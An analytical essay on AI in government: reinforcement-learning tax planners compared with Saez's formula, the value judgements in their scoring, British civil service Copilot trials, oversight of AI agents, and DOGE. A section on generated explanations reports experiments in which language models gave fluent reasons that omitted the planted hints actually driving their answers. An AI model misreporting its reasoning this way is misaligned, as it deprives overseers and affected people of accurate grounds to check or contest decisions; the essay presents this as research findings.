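2. At the start of each simulated year, a program called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It has data on market prices and on what each worker owns, but not on how skilled anyone is.
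3. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers.
4. Each worker's reward rises with the coins it has and falls with the effort it has spent. The planner's reward rises with a score for the whole economy.
5. The training procedure adjusts the workers and the planner so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Then the simulation runs again. The main phase of training lasts a billion steps.

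One version of the score was equality multiplied by total income, where equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Another was an average of the workers' own rewards, weighted toward poorer workers.

Training the workers and the planner together is hard because the tax rates keep changing as the workers adapt, and the planner may judge a tax by workers who have not yet learned to respond to it. High taxes early in training can also teach workers that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then exposed them to largely random rates, and only gradually let the planner set rates to pursue its goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that workers who have faced a wide range of rates learn to take the current rate into account.

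Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at each level of income, meaning the share that the state should take of each additional coin:

*marginal rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)*

Here *G* is the weight the government gives to extra money for people above that income. The number *a* depends on how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more, and *e* measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. If *G* is 0.5, *a* is 2 and *e* is 0.25, the rate is 50 per cent. If people respond twice as strongly, so that *e* is 0.5, the rate falls to 33 per cent. Economists can try to estimate *a* and *e* from data, but *G* is a value judgement.

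In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the planner's tax rates were nearly the same as those from Saez's formula. In the economy with trade and houses, equality times total income was higher under the planner than under the formula, by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. The comparison was fair in one respect, because Zheng and colleagues had searched for the value of *e* with which the formula performed best.

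The formula performed worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the planner in the simulation raised the rate on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, which reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who made their living selling these materials and earned far too little to pay the higher rate themselves.

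High earners also learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one year to another. Under hypothetical rates of 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 60. Shifting income saved tax under the planner's rates because they did not rise steadily with income. Zheng and colleagues did not find this behaviour under rates modelled on the progressive American income tax.

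The simulated economy is much simpler than a real one. Its workers never fall ill, retire or run a company, and it has little basis in real data beyond a rough match to the shape of the American income distribution. The planner's rates also depended on the map and on which workers started near the best resources, so nobody could safely apply them to another economy. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the results were not ready for use as real policy.

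They also found it impossible to explain the rates intuitively. This might matter less to a tax official than it seems, because the planner produces a short table of rates that is the same for everyone and that workers know before the year begins. An official could apply the table, and a taxpayer could check her bill against it, much as in Weber's model. The change comes earlier, when a legislature would normally have to explain why it wants one rate and not another. The only explanation for the planner's rates is that they scored highest in the simulation. Weber would have recognised this as a reason, since it rests on weighing means against ends, and a citizen can dispute it by criticising either the simulation or the score.

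She might have plenty to criticise. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's creators, reports that the planner's marginal rates exceeded 50 per cent at every level of income and reached 80 per cent on lower incomes. These rates are less harsh than they sound because all workers receive equal payments, so low earners may get back more than they pay. Even so, Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that governments would consider such rates.

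### Later simulations

More recent projects use language models. In Karten, Li and colleagues' *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model plays up to 100 workers, each with a short biography based on American census data. One is an entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Another language model sets the tax rates.

Saez's approach did better than the planner in both direct comparisons, although Karten and colleagues report in their abstract that the planner improves on it. With the seven American tax brackets, the planner raised the welfare score by 93 per cent compared with the actual federal rates, while a Saez-style search for better rates raised it by 114 per cent. Karten and colleagues conclude that the planner comes within 10 to 35 per cent of the optimum.

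Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, report a clearer win for AI. Their language model set tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months, and in the long run it beat both Saez's formula and the American federal rates on equality multiplied by average wealth. The economy without taxes had the lowest productivity in *TaxAgent* but always had the highest in the AI Economist. *TaxAgent* measures productivity by wealth and the AI Economist by income. Still, whether taxes reduce output is one of the main things a government would want to learn from a simulation, and these two give different answers.

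Both projects model a single government, as does the thought experiment, where the system learns only about what happens within the country's borders. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models several competing governments. Each sets its own taxes, and capital flows out of a country that taxes it more heavily than average. With two governments, the paper's method reduced income inequality by 5.0 per cent and raised output by 4.1 per cent compared with a standard learning method. The paper does not compare the method with Saez's formula, so the figures do not show a gain over economic theory. But the thought experiment leaves out the possibility that when one state optimises its taxes, a neighbour's system may adapt in response.

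### Choosing the goal

All these systems search for the best taxes by the standard their designers gave them. A small example shows how much the choice of taxes depends on that standard. Suppose three tax policies would leave the same four people with the incomes below.

| Policy | Incomes | Total income | Gini coefficient | Equality | Equality × total | Poorest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
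| A | 10, 20, 30, 140 | **200** | 0.500 | 0.333 | 66.7 | 10 |
| B | 25, 30, 40, 85 | 180 | 0.264 | 0.648 | **116.7** | 25 |
| C | 28, 28, 30, 34 | 120 | 0.042 | 0.944 | 113.3 | **28** |

To find the Gini coefficient for policy A, take the difference between the incomes of each pair of people. The six differences are 10, 20, 130, 10, 120 and 110, which add up to 400. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 800, and divides by twice the number of people times their total income:

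*Gini = 800 ÷ (2 × 4 × 200) = 0.5*

Zheng and colleagues then define equality, for *N* people, as follows:

*equality = 1 − N ÷ (N − 1) × Gini = 1 − 4/3 × 0.5 = 0.333*

The factor *N ÷ (N − 1)* makes equality exactly 0 when one person has everything. Multiplying 0.333 by the total income of 200 gives 66.7.

A government that wants the highest total income should choose A, one that follows the AI Economist's score should choose B, and one that cares most about the worst-off person, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, should choose C. A government that cared only about the Gini coefficient would also choose C, but it would prefer four incomes of 5 to any of the three. Mökander and Schroeder foresee this danger and suggest Rawls's principle as a possible safeguard.

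Computing cannot show which of these goals is right. A better program would more quickly find the taxes that lead to B, but someone would first have to choose B. Mökander and Schroeder describe this limit when they write that science can provide the means but cannot dictate the ends.

A formula can also contain value judgements that are easy to miss. Equality times total income sounds like a balance between two aims. For four people, however, some algebra turns it into this:

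*score = 2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest*

The richest person's income has zero weight in the score, which would still be 116.7 if that person earned 185 under policy B instead of 85. Many people might accept these weights, but few would guess them from the description.

A technical decision made only for numerical stability can similarly change which society the system optimises for. Guo and colleagues also multiply output by a measure of equality, but they use the logarithm of output to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Applied to the incomes in the table, this kind of formula scores C above B, because a logarithm shrinks large differences in output. If the same incomes are expressed in hundreds of coins, B scores above C again.

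### Three objections to a system that works

Mökander and Schroeder argue that an AI-designed tax system would create three tensions even if it worked as intended: it would exclude other political values, override citizens' sense of what they owe each other, and weaken the idea that people determine their own lives.

A reinforcement learning system ignores anything outside its goal and explicit constraints. Wang and colleagues asked their language model to balance equality and productivity. Inflation ran at about 8 per cent under its taxes, and Saez's formula controlled it better. In Mökander and Schroeder's example, the system neglects freedom, which they think can never be fully reconciled with equality.

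This objection depends partly on how they set up the thought experiment. They assume that the country has agreed on a single goal, then find that the system neglects the others. They acknowledge that any realistic goal would combine several measures. But adding measures does not remove the difficulty, because someone then has to decide how much weight each value gets in the formula. Parliaments often avoid this decision. Some members may vote for a child allowance to support families and others to reduce poverty, and they can pass the law without agreeing on which matters more. An optimising system would force them to agree, or leave the decision to whoever writes the formula.

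The objection about obligations draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should value each other for their own sake and not merely as means. Many citizens think of taxes as a contribution to a shared society. The system would instead study each person or group to find out how to extract the most from them. The AI Economist's score fits this description closely because it gives no weight to the top earner's own income, so that worker affects the score only as a source of money for the others.

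The simulations cannot show what would happen to people's sense of obligation, because they either leave it out or convert it into a number. The *AI Economist* scores its simulated workers only on coins and effort. The *LLM Economist* allows workers to have opinions about taxes, but it treats dissatisfaction as a fixed deduction from a worker's score.

Some evidence in Mökander and Schroeder's own article points the other way. They cite research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma, who found that people are more willing to obey laws and trust institutions when the rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. Sweden's tax system is highly rationalised, and anyone can find out what others pay. Swedes resent taxes less than Americans, who suspect that everyone else is getting a better deal. Impersonal rules can evidently support a sense of mutual obligation, but it is much more doubtful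 that tax rates nobody can explain would do so.

The threat to self-determination depends on what the system may influence. Taxes already change behaviour, and Mökander and Schroeder note that the United States makes unusually heavy use of them to reward some activities and discourage others. The system they describe would also use what it learned about citizens to shape their attitudes and preferences, so that they came to support the policy. Citizens are supposed to choose the goal, but their approval would no longer be an independent check on the system because the system would have shaped what they want.

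This seems the most serious of the three objections, but it applies to one design, not to optimisation in general. The planner in the AI Economist can change only tax rates, and what the workers care about stays the same. A legislature could impose a similar limit, but it would be harder to enforce with real people, whose views on fairness may shift as they get used to a tax, even if no one intends it.

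### Would transparency and fairness rules make things worse?

Mökander and Schroeder claim that demands for fair, transparent and accountable AI can deepen rationalisation. Fairness rules for taxes offer some support for this. To check whether a tax disadvantages an ethnic group, officials need data on ethnicity and income, so the state has to record more about its citizens. The Dutch grants agency DUO had no statistics on students' origins and could not have detected its indirect discrimination without them.

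A demand for transparency, by contrast, could restrain the search for the most efficient means, which Mökander and Schroeder regard as the core of rationalisation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that there is a trade-off between how simple a tax policy is and how well it scores, so a parliament that insisted on rates it could explain to voters might have to accept a lower score.

However, it would strengthen rationalisation in Weber's formal sense, since people can plan around rules that are simple and stable. Mökander and Schroeder are right that transparency belongs to the same tradition as bureaucracy, but here it would restore a protection that optimisation had weakened. That protection is badly needed in the thought experiment, because if the system keeps revising the rates, someone who takes out a mortgage or starts a business cannot know what tax she will pay in a few years.

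Mökander and Schroeder themselves want guardrails to ensure that the state carries out democratically chosen aims consistently and transparently. Their objection is best read as a warning that such rules are not enough, because a perfectly documented system can still pursue a goal that people would reject if they thought about it.

### Who decides on the goal?

Mökander and Schroeder think that having to state a goal for tax policy would benefit democracy, because few citizens can follow the details of tax law, but everyone can discuss whether the state should try to reduce inequality, and by how much.

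The four incomes in the table support this argument. Once a government has published its formula, a critic can work out that the richest person's income counts for nothing, which she could not do with a finance minister's private judgement. But someone has to do the algebra and explain it to others. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a government could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide behind its results. Publishing the formula makes this harder, provided people outside the government can also examine the simulation.

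People could also vote on results instead of formulas. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which four players received coins and could put some of them into a common fund, which grew before a program shared it out. In some games one player received 10 coins a round and the others as few as 2. The researchers trained the program to share out the fund in the way that would win the most votes. It learned to reward players for how much they gave relative to what they had, and to return little to anyone who gave less than about half their coins. New groups of players preferred this to the rules the researchers had designed, and to the rules of human players who were given the job of sharing out the fund.

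Majority rule is itself one way of weighing people's interests against each other, so voting does not remove the need to choose an end. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that majority rule may override legitimate minority views. In one three-worker run of the *LLM Economist*, two workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off than the other two. Mökander and Schroeder add that people who are outvoted may experience the majority's will as another impersonal force.

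In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly debated a much broader handover of decisions, in which people would willingly step aside for AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

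Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now. Tax policy is hard to assign to just one of these questions, because finding the rates that best serve a given goal is a technical task for a finance ministry, but taxpayers are bound by those rates as law. Which question applies depends largely on whether parliament still votes on the rates. If a ministry uses a simulation to prepare a proposal, parliament can reject the rates before anyone has to pay them. In Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment, the system puts each change into effect automatically, and parliament can object only afterwards.

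## Language models in the British civil service

British civil servants most commonly use AI to summarise meetings, draft emails and find documents, by asking a language model. Much of this resembles the mechanical work that Charles Trevelyan wanted in 1848 to give to a lower class of clerk. But while a clerk's copies of a letter were supposed to be identical, a language model may produce a different draft each time it is given the same request. Weber's administration follows general rules whose results people can work out beforehand, so it is not obvious that such a tool belongs in it.

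### What departments use

Thousands of civil servants have used Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a simpler, free version in April 2025 (*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026).

The government has also developed its own tools, named Humphrey after the senior official in the television comedy *Yes, Minister*. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* lists four of them. Redbox prepares briefings, Parlex analyses decades of parliamentary debates, and Lex helps with legal research. Consult sorts replies to public consultations, which can number in the thousands. This work used to take months and cost about £100,000 per consultation. Someone still has to decide which themes to count, much as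 census officials decided which age groups to tabulate, and a reply that fits no theme is easily overlooked. In 2023 the government began testing GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance.

In January 2026 the government published a digital strategy promising to transform how the state operates, according to Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026). In July, the trade publication's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (2026) raised the possibility that AI was "a solution looking for a problem".

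### How an official drafts a briefing

The steps below show how an official might brief a minister on a scheme for small exporters. They are based on two evaluations of Copilot, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

1. She types a request, such as "Draft a two-page briefing on how firms have used the scheme".
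2. Copilot searches the files and emails she has permission to open and selects passages that seem relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The language model receives her request together with these passages and generates a draft.
4. She checks and rewrites it. Users at the business department changed American spellings, adjusted the tone and corrected false statements.
5. She should add the department's notice that AI helped with the work. Nobody mentioned this notice in interviews, although some staff added it when evaluators watched them work.

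Weber thought it important that long-serving officials had power partly because they knew what was in the files. A newcomer with a good search tool can now find much of that information in a minute. The search can also return documents that the department should never have given her access to.

### The same question, a different answer

A language model's answers vary because of how it generates text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), the program draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the process repeats. If "may" has a probability of 60 per cent, "must" 30 per cent and "should" 10 per cent, the chance that two runs pick the same word is:

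*0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46*

Language models choose words partly at random, and each word depends on the earlier ones, so a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer. This hardly matters in an email that somebody reads before sending, but it would matter a great deal if a benefits office let a model decide borderline claims. A coded rule would always give two people with exactly the same facts the same decision, whereas a model that accepted their claim in 90 per cent of runs would give them different decisions 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

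Human officials are inconsistent too, as students who dealt with the old Dutch grants office knew. But a superior can correct a clerk who is stricter than the rest, whereas two results from a language model can differ because of a random draw, without anyone having misread anything.

An agency can remove most of this variation by setting the program always to choose the most probable word. The answers are then repeatable, but not necessarily calculable in the sense that mattered to Weber's businessmen, who wanted to know before they acted what a court would decide. The model may give a different result if a claimant states the same facts in different words, and she cannot work out from the statute which wording will help her. The supplier may also replace the model.

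Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, list varying outputs as one reason a regulator can have formal authority over a system but be unable to verify what it does. They contrast today's government with the industrial state, whose machinery was meant to turn defined inputs into predictable outputs, and argue that good government in the digital age does not inherit that model. Co-author Jakob Mökander also made, with Schroeder, the fullest case that AI continues rationalisation. The two positions are compatible if governments are calculating more while relying less on rules that outsiders can follow. That would confirm the broad continuity claim and count against the narrow one.

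So far the British trials have mostly avoided the problem, because staff used Copilot to write and search, not to decide cases. In its trial, the Department for Work and Pensions gave no Copilot licences to jobcentre staff. If an official or a coded rule makes the decision and the model only helps with the wording, the decision can remain as calculable as before.

### Forecasts and self-reported savings

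The best-known early forecast came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimated that central government carries out about a billion transactions with the public each year, of which 143 million are complex but repetitive. It rated 84 per cent of these as highly automatable. Saving one minute on each of the 143 million would free about 1,200 person-years of work.

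The one-minute saving is an assumption chosen to show the scale. Even if departments achieved it, the 1,200 person-years saved would be about a quarter of one per cent of the annual work of Britain's roughly 500,000 civil servants. The number of transactions is also uncertain. Straub and colleagues found figures for only 118 of the 377 services they studied, many of them from 2017 or earlier, and estimated the rest mainly from visits to each service's web page.

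The 84 per cent figure is based on descriptions of tasks, not on observed automation. Straub and colleagues borrowed a method from labour economics that treats a service as more automatable the more routine tasks it contains, on the grounds that routine tasks are easier to express as explicit rules. The method therefore mainly identifies work suited to rule-based software, which the Dutch agencies were using decades earlier. To see what language models might add, the researchers separately graded 20 busy services that had scored low on routine work.

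The Government Digital Service then ran a much larger trial with real users. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, twelve organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. In a survey near the end, 7,115 of them estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Seventeen per cent of users noticed no clear saving, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it.

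People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. The respondents were also keen users, with 82 per cent using Copilot at least several times a week. There was no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, and adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher than non-users on a seven-point scale. But staff had received licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through a manager or a colleague's nomination, and the department had not surveyed them before the trial. All the outcomes were still self-reported.

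### What the business department found

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the cross-government trial but also ran its own evaluation, which was more sceptical. About 70 per cent of its 1,000 licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 people supplied usable diaries describing 1,424 uses of Copilot.

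The diaries recorded how long each task took and how long the person thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators then corrected the savings by counting time as a loss if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. The average saving on drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but for data analysis it fell from 2 hours to 0.6. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

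The two evaluations differ on some tasks. Staff in the cross-government survey reported saving 19 minutes on presentations and 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings. The business department's diaries showed no average time saving on presentations, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer. The software and the period were much the same, so much of the difference probably comes from how the evaluators asked about time savings and counted them.

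Microsoft's usage data also suggest that the saving of 26 minutes a day reported across government is too high for the average licence holder. The business department's staff made an average of 72 requests or other actions in Copilot over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have had to save nearly 23 minutes with each action. The people who answered the cross-government survey probably used Copilot more than this.

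The department measured actual output only in a small exercise. Evaluators watched six staff do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without | Quality, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 7.5 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Summaries of reports | 12.6 / 41.6 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
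| Slides | 10.8 / 18.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With eleven people spread over four tasks, one unusually able person could change any of these averages. Still, the slide task shows why time saved is a poor measure of productivity. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much less accurate and somebody would have had to correct them.

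The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on this because measuring productivity gains was not a main aim of the evaluation. The finding therefore does not rule out gains. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time they saved on work they thought more valuable, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

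Copilot helped some people in ways other than saving time. An official with a hearing disability could now take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something. Legal and policy staff found it less useful. One explained that in legal text "it's important that every word is right". Twenty-two per cent of respondents had noticed Copilot presenting something false or misleading as fact, a figure that excludes errors nobody spotted.

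All these trials used models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The scores for slides and spreadsheets are therefore a poor guide to what the software can do at the end of 2026, but self-reported savings are still weak evidence. Evaluations appear slowly compared with new models. The department published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), its report on the drafting assistant Redbox, eighteen months after the trial ended.

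### Who answers for the result?

Weber's official has trained for the job, answers to a superior and feels bound by duty. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson explain why this arrangement needs human beings. Officials accept what political scientists call a public service bargain. They give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for a secure career and little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The bargain holds because the state can reward and punish officials, who care about their rank, income and liberty.

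A language model cannot make this bargain. Its operators can erase its memory or change how it responds to incentives whenever they like, so no penalty has a lasting effect on it. Withdrawing a faulty program may protect the public, but Schmitz and Bryson think it no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for what happens when people treat an AI system as responsible and so fail to notice that no human being is. An office that explains a wrongful refusal by saying that "the AI decided" has created one. They argue that ethics sinks result from choices about how to design the software and the institution around it, and that an agency can avoid them by following three rules. People must answer for every decision that AI affects. They must be able to verify that the system works correctly. And the agency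 should use AI only where it does not undermine the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can follow the second rule even though nobody can fully trace how a large model produces its output. Officials can check the output without understanding the mechanism, just as managers already oversee staff whose brains they cannot inspect. For example, if a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right.

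This works well for two short documents, but checking takes time. In the business department's exercise, Copilot users summarised reports 29 minutes faster than colleagues without it. Someone has to read the report to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important, and that would use up much of the time saved. Staff who used Copilot for emails or meeting notes said that in about half of cases they spent less time checking than they would have without it. The drafts may have needed less checking, or staff may have become less careful.

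Naming a responsible person is not enough either. Schmitz and Bryson cite the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who warned of "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for a system they could not control. An official who has to approve 200 generated letters in a morning would be in that position.

Their central claim is right in one sense, since legislators and managers can always decide who answers for what. But it is hard to imagine a case that would refute it, because one can attribute any loss of responsibility to bad design. Responsibility can also disappear without anyone mistaking a machine for a moral agent. In the Dutch childcare scandal, debt collectors acted on a tick box they had misunderstood, and nobody thought the tick box was responsible. Language models add a risk because they communicate as people do, and Schmitz and Bryson cite research suggesting that such systems influence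 officials' judgement more.

### Overseeing agents

An AI agent might search a database, fill in a form and send a message before anyone checks its work. Schmitz, Jonathan Rystrøm and Jan Batzner interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* to find out whether public bodies could supervise such agents. The officials came from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

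The officials' agencies mostly oversaw AI through the same procedures as any other digital project. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could each veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as when a team wanted to process a new kind of data, and oversight largely stopped once the units had given their approval. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial. Some teams cut down their plans before the units saw them, which at least one official called self-censorship. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

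This kind of oversight suits software that does the same thing every day, but agents act too often for it. An agent that handled 300 cases a day, with 20 steps in each, would take 6,000 actions. Reviewing each action for two minutes would take 200 hours, the full working day of about 27 people. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the daily supervision themselves, with some central coordination. Officials reported more success where steering groups brought project staff and oversight experts together across the usual boundaries.

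The proposal departs from Weber's fixed jurisdictions, in which one office does the work and another checks it. It also adds duties for staff who, interviewees said, were already overworked and often had few digital skills.

The sample was only six people, all of whom had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. They described how their agencies supervised existing projects, so the difficulties with agents are largely a prediction. Britain's trials provide a little supporting evidence. The Government Digital Service reports that when participants tried Copilot agents on a folder of files, the agents struggled to identify which documents they had used. An official who had to supervise such an agent, or answer an appeal against what it did, would lack a reliable record of the documents behind its work.

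### What is lost when there are fewer officials

Lipsky held that officials need discretion because no rules cover every case, and software that handled more kinds of cases would reduce that need. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, whose work Schmitz and Bryson discuss, gives another reason for discretion, which better software would not remove. Officials differ in their moral outlook, and those differences help keep an agency stable because colleagues correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares AI to one of Zacka's types, the indifferent official, and fears that agencies using it will have the same disposition in every post.

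Schmitz and Bryson largely accept this danger. They add that an agency with too few people may lose its knowledge of how things work and its ability to resist a government that turns to extreme policies. The agency may also come to depend on a supplier that goes bankrupt or loses interest in the product.

Sandra Palmen's memo in the Dutch childcare scandal shows what such an official can contribute, but it was ignored, and having officials with different consciences is of limited use if nobody has to listen to them. Differences between officials can also harm the public, as they did in the old Dutch grants office. They seem most valuable when officials argue with their superiors about a policy, and least valuable when each official privately decides what a claimant deserves.

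Engin and colleagues describe governing as a craft, which includes knowing when to present evidence to a minister and whether a proposal is feasible. They leave open whether agents might learn something like this craft. But they argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, however good the machine's judgement becomes, because accountability is part of what governing means. They call these decisions the "non-delegable core", and they say a person's formal presence in the process is not enough.

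This argument still holds as AI improves, while objections based on errors may not. It also allows the use of the British drafting tools, provided the official who signs a briefing has really considered it. Policy staff in the cross-government trial reported that Copilot struggled when sources contained conflicting opinions. Better models may handle such conflicts well, which will make officials more tempted to sign briefings without reading them.

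### Is a generated explanation the reason for a decision?

Suppose an office lets a language model assess applications for a hardship grant. The model refuses one applicant, Amira, and generates a letter saying that her savings exceed the limit. The letter cites a rule and a fact, so it appears to give the "rationally debatable" reasons that Weber expected. Amira can reply that the office has misread her bank statement. But if something else led the model to refuse her, such as the way she phrased her application, she may win that argument and still receive a second refusal with a new explanation.

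Experiments show that language models can explain an answer without mentioning what influenced it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models with example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A for a new question, even when it was wrong. They gave plausible arguments for A that almost never mentioned the pattern.

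In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They put hints about the answer into the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The tests used planted hints and models that are now old, so the percentages do not apply to a government office in 2026. But the tests show that a fluent, relevant explanation can leave out what produced the answer.

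People also invent respectable reasons for what they have already decided, and courts cannot look inside an official's head. Even so, an official who signs a reason commits her office to a ground that it should apply to the next person too, and her superior can question her about it. A model can generate the same reason but cannot take responsibility for it. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, whom Schmitz and Bryson cite, argue that giving reasons can be a moral act.

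An office can partly test whether an explanation is accurate. Schmitz and Bryson adopt the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea that an adequate explanation should hold up under small changes, identify causes and show what people contributed. In Amira's case, a tester could lower her savings below the limit, keep everything else the same and run the assessment again. If the model still refuses her, savings were not the whole reason. The tester could then reword her application without changing any facts, which should not affect the result. Because the model's answers can vary even when the application is the same, the tester would need to run each version many times.

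A generated explanation can count as the reason for refusing Amira a grant if a coded rule compared her savings with the limit and the model only worded the result. It can also count if an official checked the rule and the facts herself and would have approved the grant had Amira's savings been lower. If the model made the decision and wrote the letter, the explanation is only a hypothesis about why it refused her. An appeal body that receives only the letter can check whether the stated ground is lawful and supported by the facts, but it cannot tell whether that ground decided the case.

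## AI in the hands of the US Department of Government Efficiency

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025 and soon told it to cut federal spending, staff and regulations. Its staff used language models to help decide which contracts to cancel and which rules to repeal. The European agencies had used software to do their own work faster or more consistently, whereas DOGE used it to find work that the government could stop doing. This is the hardest case for the continuity argument, because people who want less bureaucracy would seem unlikely to choose a technology that strengthens it.

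*DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how Trump renamed an existing technology unit the U.S. DOGE Service and made it a separate body within the Executive Office of the President, not a department. Agencies also had to set up their own DOGE teams. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs and to review their regulations, contracts and grants with these teams. GAO identified 206 people who worked on this from within the Executive Office up to January 2026. At least 128 of them had left by the end of that month.

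### Staff, savings and databases

Twenty-two major agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees, more than 11 per cent of their workforce, between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The Department of Education shrank by over 45 per cent and the Department of Homeland Security by about 1 per cent. These uneven cuts suggest that the administration was choosing which tasks the state should perform, as well as trying to reduce their cost.

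AI was not the main means of reducing staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* counts 386,826 departures in the first year. Of these, 136,822 were deferred resignations, in which employees agreed to leave and stayed on the payroll for some months. Agencies also restricted hiring, so many posts stayed empty.

DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $110 billion on contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of these savings were wrong or lacked evidence. DOGE listed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer services at military clinics and hospitals, but nobody had ended or reduced that contract. For 96 per cent of the savings on grants, DOGE had not published enough information for GAO to check the method. Weber's officials keep files partly so that others can examine what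 they did, but DOGE did not respond when GAO asked for information and interviews.

DOGE also sought access to the agencies' databases. Trump had told it to make their networks and systems work together. *Treasury Didn't Protect Data During DOGE Reviews, GAO Says* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the Treasury did not fully apply important security protocols to DOGE staff. At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, an IT employee told Congress that DOGE team members had unlawfully entered the case system and exposed its data to theft. GAO notes that the board's inspector general was investigating these allegations.

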